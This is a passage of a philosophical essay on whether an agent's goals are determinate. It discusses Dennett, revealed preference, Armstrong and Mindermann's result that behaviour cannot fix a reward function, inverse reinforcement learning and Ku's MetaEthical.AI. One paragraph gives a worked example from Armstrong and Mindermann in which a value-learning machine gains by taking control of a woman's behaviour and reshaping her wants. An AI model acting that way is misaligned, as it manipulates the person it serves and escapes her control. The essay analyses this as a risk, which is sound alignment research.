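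The boundary problem is the weakest reason to think goals are indeterminate, because Ana and the pair can be two agents with different goals. Ana could also have two definite desires when her hand and her instructions conflict, unless we insist that she wants one thing overall. Only the problem of what her craving is about could make a single desire of a single agent indeterminate.

People's need to know the time settles how they read a clock. Percy argues that an observer's interests can't settle the three choices in the same way for consciousness, because the observer's point of view is what needs explaining. The same problem seems to arise for goals, since an observer's interests are themselves goals.

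### Goals by degrees

A milder version of the view keeps all the interpretations but weights them by simplicity, reliability and counterfactual robustness. An interpretation is simple if one short rule translates the physical states, such as "high voltage is 1" for every wire in a computer. It is reliable if small disturbances wouldn't break the match, and counterfactually robust if the system would also have followed the algorithm on other inputs. Putnam's reading of the rock meets none of these criteria well. A system then has a goal to a degree that depends on the weight of the interpretations that include that goal.

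Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, applies weights to goals directly, without going through algorithms. The setting is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change state by a fixed rule, where nothing comes labelled as an agent. For a pattern of cells s and a utility function u, the weight comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) ÷ P(s)

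P(u) is how plausible the goal u is before we look at the pattern, and it is higher for goals with shorter descriptions. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked s. This probability is low if countless other patterns would serve u equally well, which is why we don't conclude that everything that increases disorder wants disorder. The pattern's welfare is the weighted average of all the utility functions. Oesterheld relies on the assumption that, for meaningless patterns, only utility functions that rate all outcomes the same get high weights, so something like a rock should count as indifferent.

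Oesterheld holds that we only imagine a real utility function behind the formula's weights, although the formula looks like a way of guessing one.

A small case shows how much depends on the weighting rule. The two-room heating controller, which heats when A + B < 40, might have any of three goals:

- Average: keep the average temperature at 20 °C.
- Each: keep each room at 20 °C.
- Bespoke: have the boiler on exactly when A + B < 40.

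Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone with the average goal would choose this controller with probability 0.5, someone with the each-room goal with probability 0.25, and someone with the bespoke goal with certainty. Suppose also that each extra bit in a goal's description halves its prior plausibility. The length of a description depends on the language. In a language with a short word for "average", the three goals might take 5, 7 and 12 bits, which makes their weights proportional to 0.5 × 2⁻⁵, 0.25 × 2⁻⁷ and 1 × 2⁻¹², or 64 : 8 : 1. In a language with a short word for "each" instead, they might take 7, 5 and 12 bits.

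| Weighting rule | Average | Each | Bespoke | Satisfaction at 10 °C and 30 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short word for "average" | 88% | 11% | 1% | 0.89 |
| Short word for "each" | 33% | 65% | 2% | 0.35 |
| No penalty for length | 29% | 14% | 57% | 0.86 |

Each rule ranks a different goal first. The last column gives the total weight of the goals that the controller achieves when one room is at 10 °C, the other is at 30 °C and the boiler stays off. Depending on the rule, the controller achieves most of its goals by weight, or only about a third.

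Counterfactual robustness matters for goals too, because if the rooms have always been equally warm and we count only what has happened, the controller serves the average and each-room goals equally well. Raising the each-room probability to 0.5 changes the first row to 79%, 20% and 1%.

### Calculators and chosen weights

One objection is that if nothing settles what a system computes, then nothing settles whether a pocket calculator adds, and surely it does. Hemmo and Shenker reply that a laptop runs a word processor relative to people whose senses and brains respond to it in a certain way. Stoica similarly says that the user interface establishes a convention. On either account, we can still say that calculators add, because we use them. But this reply doesn't work for human goals, because nobody reads a person's brain through a display. An AI model does have users, but their conventions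 may settle only what they want from it.

Weighting gives a more determinate answer about calculators. One simple code for the digits makes every sum come out right, and most rival readings need a more complicated code, so addition gets most of the weight. But weighting can't break an exact tie. For the gate that computes AND if high voltage means true and OR if it means false, each reading would still get half the weight.

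The other objection is that people choose the weights rather than discover them. Oesterheld concedes this, calling the prior probabilities "ultimately subjective". Scientists who favour simple theories also have to measure simplicity in some language, but their weights are judgements about what the world is like, and new evidence can show that those judgements were bad. If there is no actual goal for the weights to be about, it is unclear what could show that a weight was wrong.

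A better reply is that the choice of language sometimes makes little difference. Suppose someone with the each-room goal would choose the controller only once in 2,000 times. The average goal then gets 98% of the weight in the language with a short word for "average" and 94% in the other. With no penalty for length, the bespoke goal still gets the most weight, so some preference for simplicity is essential. Some systems' goals would therefore be more indeterminate than others'. A brain has far more structure than a heating controller, and one goal might fit that structure thousands of times better than any rival, or several might fit about equally well. We can't yet use Oesterheld's formula to find out which, because nobody knows how to calculate its terms for a real brain.

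## The view that behaviour fixes goals, and the planner–reward result against it

People can usually tell what a friend wants from what the friend says and does, without knowing which algorithm the friend's brain runs. Some philosophers and economists conclude that a goal is a pattern in what a system does or would do. If they are right, premise (3), that goals are features of the algorithm, is false. The two-room heating controller would have the same goals whether it averaged the temperatures or added up the shortfalls.

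On this view, a system has definite goals only if its behaviour is enough to determine them. The main obstacle is Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

The best-known defender of the view is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. The design stance is to assume that it will work as its maker intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to observe, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that anything this method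 predicts reliably, in many situations, really has beliefs and desires.

Under this method, we first assign the agent desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then add desires for whatever it believes to be a means to them. A strange or self-destructive desire needs a special explanation. We also start by assuming the agent is perfectly rational, and weaken that assumption as far as the circumstances require.

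Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains why such patterns are more than an observer's interpretation. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, except that a few dots have the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the alternation and then listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, restates this as the view that patterns exist objectively because of mathematical facts about how far data can be compressed. On this account, beliefs and desires are part of a short description of what would otherwise be an enormous list of movements.

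Dennett also made similar pictures by a very different process. He started with fuzzy clusters of dots and ran a program that repeatedly picked three dots in a column and gave them all the majority colour, which gradually produced sharp bars. One can tell the two kinds of picture apart by measuring carefully, but he thinks it can be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as the same bars. Similarly, someone who denies premise (3) can accept that two brains run different algorithms and still say that both want water.

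Dennett allows that behaviour may not settle what someone wants. He imagines Brown and Jones, who have different accounts of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. The accounts mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions, even about whether she will take her own life. Each account is sometimes wrong, and its defender treats the failures as noise. If both predict her behaviour equally well in the long run, Dennett says, no deeper fact makes one of them the true account of Ella's mind. He thinks this indeterminacy is more serious than a choice between two temperature scales, which is how the philosopher Donald Davidson saw such cases.

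A footnote in the same paper describes a case closer to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Two people agree exactly on everything a device will do, but interpret it as two different Turing machines (simple abstract models of a computer). On both interpretations the device sometimes makes errors, but the two people disagree about which outputs are the errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which machine it really is. Much of working out what a person wants is deciding which of their actions were mistakes, so goals could be indeterminate for the same reason.

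Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a system as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program can do the interpreting. The test could favour Brown or Jones, but they would tie if their programs were about equally short.

### What choices reveal

Economists have a more precise version of the behavioural view. In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed, someone who takes an apple when a pear was available at the same price thereby shows that they prefer the apple. The strongest uniqueness result in this tradition is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. As HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern* explains, they started with preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each, and derived preferences between outcomes from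 those. They assumed that an agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a gamble that gives L or N to one that gives M or N with the same probabilities.

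If all four hold, there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of u over the lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Any other function v that also represents the agent's preferences in this way has the form v = au + b, where a is positive. The agent's preferences therefore fix u except for its scale and zero point.

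Suppose Carla prefers a concert to a film and a film to staying at home. We can assign the concert a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between the film and a 70% chance of the concert (with home otherwise), the film must be 0.7. On a scale where the concert is 100 and home is 20, the film would be 76, which is still 70% of the way up. Squaring the original numbers would keep the ranking but put the film at 0.49, which implies that she would give up the film for a 60% chance of the concert, and she wouldn't. Her preferences over gambles therefore constrain her utility function more than her ranking of the outcomes does.

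The theorem starts from preferences, so applying it to behaviour requires assuming that people choose what they prefer. It also requires knowing what probabilities the agent has in mind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used objective chances, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that many theorists treat probabilities as degrees of belief. On that view, someone may turn down a bet because they dislike the prize or because they doubt the odds.

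People also violate the four conditions. The French economist Maurice Allais described two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function gives both choices the higher expected utility. If we set the utility of winning nothing to 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m), so 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m). The second choice requires 0.11 × u($1m) < 0.10 × u($5m).

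We could say that these people made a mistake in one of the two choices, or that they made no mistake and care about something the theorem leaves out, such as certainty. We can't tell which from their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also object to revealed preference more generally, because failing to achieve an achievable goal doesn't mean you wanted to fail.

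### Any reward fits any behaviour

Behaviour might leave a reward function undetermined for harmless or harmful reasons. Differences of scale or zero point don't matter, as with Carla's utilities. Some rewards fit equally well only because we have seen the agent in too few environments, and if the agent acts optimally, we can tell them apart by observing it in more. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) deals with a related gap, the range of things an AI might do in new situations given what it did in old ones. Its results would add little if we already knew the agent's complete policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even the complete policy doesn't determine the reward function if the agent might be irrational.

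They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p turns R into π. To see why, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function we give it. Then p(R) = π for every R.

The policy π also rules out few planners, because a planner is compatible with π if it can produce π from at least one reward function. To rank reward functions by probability, we would have to calculate how likely π is given each reward function R. That requires averaging over planners, weighted by how plausible each one is, and those weights can't come from π.

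Armstrong's blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives an example with three buttons. An agent called H can press B(0) or B(1), and an outside observer can press X. H starts by pressing B(0) every turn. Each time the observer presses X, H switches to the other button. That is H's entire algorithm. Several rewards fit, including these:

| What H wants | H's planning before X | H's planning after one press of X |
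|---|---|---|
| To press B(0) | Chooses the best button | Chooses the worst button |
| To press B(1) | Chooses the worst button | Chooses the best button |
| To press B(0) before X and B(1) after | Chooses the best button | Chooses the best button |
| To avoid B(0) before X and B(1) after | Chooses the worst button | Chooses the worst button |
| Nothing | Follows its rule | Follows its rule |

The first three rows correspond to stories we might tell about a person. If X is forced brain surgery, H wanted B(0) and the surgery overrode that. If X frees H from tiresome social obligations, H wanted B(1) all along. If X changes which button gives H pleasure, H's wants changed and H was rational throughout. Nothing in H's behaviour favours any of these stories over the others. The example also counts against the idea that a single definite algorithm would come with definite goals, since we know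 H's algorithm exactly and it contains no reward.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some chosen programming language, that outputs a description of the thing. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy π but are useless as accounts of what someone wants:

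- The person wants nothing. The reward is always 0 and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do. The reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

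They call these pairs degenerate. The last three rows of H's table are examples of them.

Favouring simpler pairs doesn't exclude the degenerate ones. Suppose the simplest pair that fits π takes n bits to describe. Running its planner on its reward function produces π, so a program of about n bits can output π. A few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For instance, "score 1 if this is the action π takes, and 0 otherwise" fully defines a reward function once we have π. If those instructions take at most c bits, no degenerate pair takes more than n + c bits. A human policy is very complicated, so n is huge, while c is the same for every policy and should be small in any ordinary programming language.

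Another construction works even on a pair that seems right. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. Take a man who eats when he is hungry. If "he likes food and is fairly sensible" fits his behaviour, so does "he hates food and is fairly consistent at getting what he hates". The negated pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it's about as simple as the original. (Whether the signs make it a different algorithm is a separate matter.)

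Both results are theorems, provided the language can express the basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any account of a person that we would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, but they support this only with three informal arguments.

A reasonable account has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In experiments on anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects a judgement, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions, so choosing one account requires information that isn't in the policy. People have searched for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years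 without finding one.

These reasons are much weaker than the proofs. The policy already contains the effects of every bias, so every description of it will be long. If people do have wants and pursue them imperfectly, the reasonable account could be the shortest description, with the degenerate pairs slightly longer. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted version called the complexity claim a strong assumption they hadn't justified, but found their later explanation convincing.

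If the conjecture is false, how much simplicity helps depends on c. Suppose the two minus signs add ten bits. A rule that halves an account's plausibility for each extra bit would favour "he likes food" over "he hates food" by 1,024 to 1. That ratio depends partly on the language the accounts are written in. In a language whose basic instruction is "find the lowest score" instead of "find the highest", "he hates food" could have the advantage.

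Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting running time as well as length. This seems to count against the hypothesis that a person wants to do exactly what they do, since a planner choosing among ten actions has to evaluate the reward ten times, and each evaluation runs the whole policy. But a planner that can read the reward's code could detect this and run the policy once. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not the negated pair, or a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

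### Why it matters which reward is right

The same reasoning seems to prove too much. We could describe the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a single law that lists every event, but nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares preferences with a theory on which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence can count for or against the angels, but this hardly matters, because both theories make the same predictions. But if we build a machine to satisfy someone's preferences, two accounts of those preferences that predict the same behaviour can lead to very different results. A reader of the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and avoids heroin. Drinking coffee may be a mistake, because they would rather not need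 it, or avoiding heroin may be the mistake, because they would want more of it once they tried it. Both accounts can fit everything the person does, but a machine acting on the second would supply heroin.

The post only partly answers the objection. The physics comparison shows why a tie between preferences has practical consequences, but the claim that simplicity would choose the wrong account still depends on the conjecture.

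If we don't know which reward is right, a compromise policy can't fully protect us. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy a machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. Regret is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the policy actually gets. Suppose a machine must make 100 button presses for H, choosing B(0) or B(1) each time, and gains one point whenever it presses the button H wants. Always pressing B(0) gives a regret of 100 if H wants B(1). Pressing each button 50 times gives a regret of 50 whichever button H wants, and any other split risks a larger regret.

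In Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix on manipulation, a machine has an incentive to make the mistake worse. Suppose it can leave a woman alone or take control of her behaviour. It assigns a 99% probability to her wants staying the same under its control, and 1% to her coming to want whatever she is then doing. Left alone, she scores 0.100 a day. Under control, she scores 0.095 by her original wants and 0.9 by the new ones. The expected score under control is 0.99 × 0.095 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.103, which is higher than 0.100, so the machine takes control. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general because the machine can choose new wants that are very easy to satisfy.

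### Goals relative to assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions to infer what a person wants. These are assumptions about the reward or the planner that we can't get from observing behaviour, such as that people mostly choose what is good for them, or that regretting a choice is evidence that it was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. Behaviour alone is compatible with any goals, but a person's goals may become definite once we add enough normative assumptions.

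This could mean that the person has definite goals which behaviour doesn't reveal, or that there are no definite goals until someone makes the assumptions. Their paper mostly suggests the first reading, since it refers to a "true decomposition" of the policy. Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* opens with the second, that neither humans nor any other agents have values unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. The theorem is compatible with both readings. It shows that behaviour isn't enough to fix goals, and goals are indeterminate only if there are no other relevant facts. The behavioural view claims that there are none, so the theorem is the biggest problem for people who hoped to avoid indeterminacy by denying premise (3).

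Dennett has an answer to the planner–reward result, because the intentional stance already contains normative assumptions. When we take it, we assign the desires an agent ought to have and assume the agent is rational until we have reason not to. Describing someone as hating food but reliably seeking it out violates both rules. A follower of Dennett can say that these rules are just what "desire" means, so they add nothing to the facts.

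I find this convincing for the negated pair, but it doesn't help much with ordinary mistakes. Dennett gives no rule for how far to lower the assumption of rationality. He says that irrational behaviour raises difficult problems of interpretation, but sets them aside. A smoker's purchases, for example, could still reflect either a wish to smoke or a failure to quit.

### Agreement, usefulness and language

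One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that people agree widely about what other people want. If a woman runs towards a bus that is about to leave, nearly everyone concludes that she wants to catch it, and she confirms it if asked. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Since their theorem applies to human observers too, they infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. The agreement also has limits, and they cite the psychologist Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

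If "wanting" gets its meaning from how people ordinarily interpret one another, then their agreement may be enough to make it true that the woman wants the bus. But people developed these habits of interpretation by dealing with other people, so they have much less reason to trust those habits when interpreting an AI model, which might make mistakes that no human would.

Another reply is that goals are useful summaries, and we should judge them by how well they help us predict. If we decide that the woman wants the bus, we can predict that she will wave at the driver. The reward for "doing exactly what she does" doesn't help us predict anything, because we have to know what she will do before we can write it down. This is a good reason to reject the degenerate pairs, and it's close to Dennett's test. But it doesn't exclude the negated pair, which gives the same predictions as the original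 with hardly any more effort.

Readers of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* go further and say that H has no goals to find. One asks what a retractable pen wants, given that it marks paper until someone presses its button. The same reader suggests that a reward function really applies to an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the one with the highest score, as a chess program does and H does not. Armstrong replies that many human values resemble H's buttons, because considerations that may or may not be relevant can change what people do.

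Even a chess program's goal can be ambiguous. If it goes to great lengths to keep its bishops, it might be trying to keep them, or it might be trying to win but overestimating what bishops are worth. To check whether a program scores consequences at all, we have to look at how it works, so accepting the reader's suggestion means giving up the idea that behaviour alone fixes goals.

A more technical reply is that the result depends on the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that it fails in some languages, such as one invented so that the reasonable account of a person is the single symbol "0" and every alternative is extremely long. They exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations be short, but what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. The language of human concepts may be a less artificial example, since "he's hungry but he's trying to lose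 weight" is very short in English. But a language in which sensible accounts of people are short has assumptions about people built into it. Choosing that language would be a way of adopting normative assumptions, though it may be a perfectly good way.

### Learning rewards and planners

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour, a field known as inverse reinforcement learning, usually avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by choosing a planner in advance, which they call a behavioural model. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), this model is a function f that maps each reward function to a policy, and a learner can distinguish R₁ from R₂ if and only if f(R₁) ≠ f(R₂). Once f is fixed, researchers can calculate how much ambiguity remains.

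The most common model is Boltzmann rationality, which treats people as making random errors but choosing better options more often. If options A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability of choosing A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

where β measures how rational the person is. Suppose someone picks A 73% of the time. This fits a reward difference of 1 with β = 1. It also fits a difference of 2 with β = 0.5, and a difference of −1 with β = −1, which is the negated pair again. Researchers exclude the last case by assuming that β is positive.

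*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses this model for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train an AI on people's choices between pairs of its outputs. Developers usually give β one fixed value, but the paper lowers it in contexts where a cognitive bias is likely to distort people's judgement. This seems sensible, but deciding which contexts those are requires a normative assumption.

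Economists use a formula of the same form but explain it with different wants, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They assume that each person always picks the option they like best, and that choices look random because observers can't see all of the person's tastes. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning instead attribute the randomness to a direct preference for varying one's choices. Both accounts give the same choice probabilities, so the two fields attribute different wants to people who behave identically.

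*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which rewards remain indistinguishable under the most common models of how behaviour depends on reward, and how far real behaviour can depart from each model before inferences about the reward go wrong. Skalse and Abate think no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains. But they cite experiments in which a wrong model caused large errors in the inferred reward and a better model reduced them. This is encouraging for practical work, though measuring the error requires already knowing the true reward.

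In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data as well. Their planner starts out roughly rational and adapts to fit a biased agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try, while Skalse and Abate note that it faced significant practical difficulties. Their method doesn't contradict the theorem, because starting near rationality is itself an assumption about the planner.

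A weaker assumption is that people don't fall too far short of their goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes an upper limit on how far short each person falls and finds all the rewards consistent with it. Data from several people with different limits can narrow the possibilities. But the method has to be given these limits, and it can never rule out that people want nothing, because someone with no goals can't fall short of them.

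Watching someone learn can tell us something about their preferences, if we assume that people learn to get what they want. A reader of Armstrong's three-button post imagines a small child choosing between a cupcake and a cricket. The child eats the cricket at first and cries, but by the fiftieth time reliably takes the cupcake, so we can conclude that the child prefers cupcakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines a formal version of this assumption, in which the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero. In general, this reveals only the learner's favourite action in each situation. It can't show how much the child prefers the cupcake or how they would rank the other foods. Assuming Boltzmann rationality reveals more about preferences, but the paper points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would already need to know the value of every action.

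Some of the ambiguity in this research comes only from missing evidence. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, while an observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time, and the user notices 90% of successes but mistakes half of failures for successes. The user then perceives success 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 74% of the time. An unbiased user whose option really succeeds 74% of the time would behave identically, so an observer who sees only their choices can never tell the two users apart.

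The observer can sometimes do better by interfering. If the observer makes the chosen option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it. A user with strong enough confirmation bias keeps choosing it, because they expected success and so reinterpret the failures. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures can identify this bias as reliably as we like, if the user is confident enough in the option beforehand. The test can fail for a user whose bias doesn't depend on their expectations. For example, someone who misses some successes but always recognises failures will respond to a run of failures as an unbiased person would.

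Interventions like this can't remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because a complete policy already includes how the person would respond to every intervention. Without normative assumptions, only something other than behaviour could remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the details of a person's algorithm might help, if we could tell what its internal variables mean.

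## The view that the brain's causal structure fixes a human utility function

Two people could act alike in every possible situation and still have brains that work differently, so there is more to know about a person than their policy. On this view, these extra facts settle what the person wants, because the brain's causal structure (which of its states bring about which others) favours one algorithm over all its rivals, and that algorithm includes the person's preferences. Anyone who holds this view denies premise (2), that no further fact selects an algorithm.

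The most explicit attempt to work out this view is June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, a computer program introduced in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019). Given a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it, the program defines the goal that an ethical AI should pursue. Ku assumes unlimited computing power, so nobody can run the program on a real brain. It is meant to define a person's values precisely, so that an AI could then try to estimate them by more practical means.

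### From a brain to a goal

The procedure starts with a causal Markov model of the brain, from which one can generate a causal model of the kind that defines an algorithm. It includes a transition function, the rule that maps each brain state and any input to the next state. Ku thinks a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of one person's brain, would probably also work.

The next step is to find the brain's decision algorithm, which describes it in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of neurons. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), Ku defines this as the algorithm that best satisfies several criteria:

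- Isomorphism: some function translates brain states into states of the algorithm. We can run the brain forward and translate the result, or translate first and run the algorithm forward, and both routes always lead to the same decision.
- Compression: the algorithm gives a much shorter description of the brain's transition function.
- Coherence: the beliefs obey the laws of probability and fit the brain's own picture of what causes what.
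- Instrumental rationality: the decisions serve the preferences.
- Ambition: the algorithm explains as much as possible.

Isomorphism is close to causal abstraction, with the translation as the alignment map. Coherence and instrumental rationality together seem to be what Ku calls charity, the principle of interpreting people as sensible where we can. Ku holds that physical states count as beliefs and desires when they play the right role in a system. To specify that role, Ku draws on Chalmers's account of implementation and Dennett's intentional stance.

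So far, a belief is only a state with a certain role, and we don't know what it is about. Ku builds up contents from sense data. The simplest states refer to their own occurrence, like "this warmth", and other contents combine simpler ones through logic and causation. A brain can refer to a fire if attributing the thought "the cause of this warmth and this crackling" explains its workings better than attributing only "this warmth". Because this rule depends on processes inside the brain, two people with identical brains have thoughts with the same content in this sense, though the thoughts may pick out different fires.

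People often want things they would rather not want. Ku therefore distinguishes first-order preferences, about what to do, from higher-order preferences, about what to value or how to decide. Ana, the smoker who gave her cigarettes to a friend, might have a first-order preference for smoking and a higher-order preference to stop valuing it. Her rational utility function is the one her decision algorithm would reach if it decided better by her own higher-order standards, with no unrelated changes to her values.

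Ku first tried to extract these standards from the brain and apply them directly, but concluded that brains are too messy for that. The revised method is to simulate every possible continuation of the person, meaning every way her thinking could develop from here, and combine the values she ends up with. A continuation gets more weight if it is likely, if she followed her higher-order standards well, and if her values changed for few other reasons. Ku calls this last factor agential identity. With some invented numbers for Ana, and assuming that we multiply the three factors, the weights might look like this:

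| What happens to Ana | Standards followed | Agential identity | Likelihood | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it over and stops valuing cigarettes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 59% |
| She keeps smoking out of habit | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 40% |
| A head injury makes her indifferent to her health | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |

The second continuation is twice as likely as the first but gets less weight, because Ana follows her own standards less well in it.

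A reader of the summary asked how to recognise a distortion, since what counts as a bias in one person may be a matter of taste in another. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. This answer is attractive because it uses the person's own standards to decide which choices are mistakes. But we can identify those standards only after choosing a decision algorithm for the brain. If two algorithms fit Ana's brain, her instructions to her friend might express a higher-order standard under one and a wish to please him under the other.

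The last step is to combine people's values. Ku restates each person's utility function in terms of the things in the world that their concepts refer to, then applies a social welfare function, a rule for merging many people's preferences into one. Ku compares the result to a centre of gravity. The first version used only each person's ranking of outcomes. A reader pointed out that this doesn't determine how someone would choose between gambles, and Ku agreed that people would have to rank gambles too.

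The compromise also depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. Suppose we measure disagreement by counting the pairs of outcomes that two people rank in opposite orders. If Ben prefers a new park to a new library and Dora prefers the library, they disagree about one pair. But if we split the library into two outcomes, one with a red door and one with a green door, they disagree about two pairs, even though neither cares about the door's color. Ku takes the list as given in this version, perhaps from the AI's model of the world.

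### Testing the criteria on a small brain

Whether this procedure yields one utility function depends on how many algorithms remain after the search. A human brain is too complicated to check, so imagine an animal that chooses between two boxes each day. On any day, either the left box contains nuts or the right box contains berries, but never both. For each box, the animal's brain stores two numbers, *a* and *b*, and multiplies them. The animal then goes to the box with the larger product.

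| Box | *a* | *b* | *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (nuts) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Right (berries) | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |

Today the animal goes right. The obvious account is that *a* is how likely it thinks the box is to contain food, and *b* is how much it wants that food. On this account, it likes berries twice as much as nuts and maximises expected utility.

Requiring isomorphism rules out many rival accounts that happen to predict a particular choice correctly. Suppose a rival account says that the brain adds *a* and *b* instead of multiplying them. The sums are 1.6 and 2.4, so this account also predicts that the animal will go right. Then the animal hears a rustle from the left box, and the values of *a* change to 0.9 and 0.1. The products are now 0.9 and 0.2, so the animal goes left. The sums are 1.9 and 2.1, so the adding account wrongly predicts right. Ku's procedure covers a brain's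 responses to all possible inputs, so an account can't pass by happening to match a few of them.

At least four accounts do pass:

| Account | *a* | *b* | Which box the animal chooses | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Belief | Desire | The one it expects to like most | Berries more than nuts |
| Swapped | Desire | Belief | The one it expects to like most | Nuts more than berries |
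| Negated | Belief | Dislike | The one it expects to like least | To avoid berries even more than nuts |
| All desire | Part of a desire | Part of a desire | The one it most wants to visit | To visit the box with the larger product |

The swapped account works because expected utility is a probability multiplied by a utility, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Dividing *b* by 3 gives probabilities of one third and two thirds, which add up to 1. On this account, the animal thinks the right box is the better bet but prefers nuts, by 0.6 to 0.4. Both products are a third of what they were, so the choice is always the same.

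Ku's summary also sets no explicit limit on how complicated the translation from brain to algorithm can be. Sutter and colleagues showed how permissive an unlimited alignment map can be. Chalmers's account of implementation would exclude some of these translations, because it ties each part of the algorithm to its own part of the brain. Compression could exclude others, but only if the length of the translation counts too. Otherwise a short algorithm could score well because a very long translation did its computation.

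Compression helps Ku more than simplicity helps when we consider behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann built their degenerate pairs from the policy, so those pairs don't describe what happens in the brain between an input and an action. Ku wants a short description of the whole transition function. If we say only that the animal wants to do whatever it does, we still have to describe *a*, *b* and the multiplication separately, so we save nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to Ku's construction.

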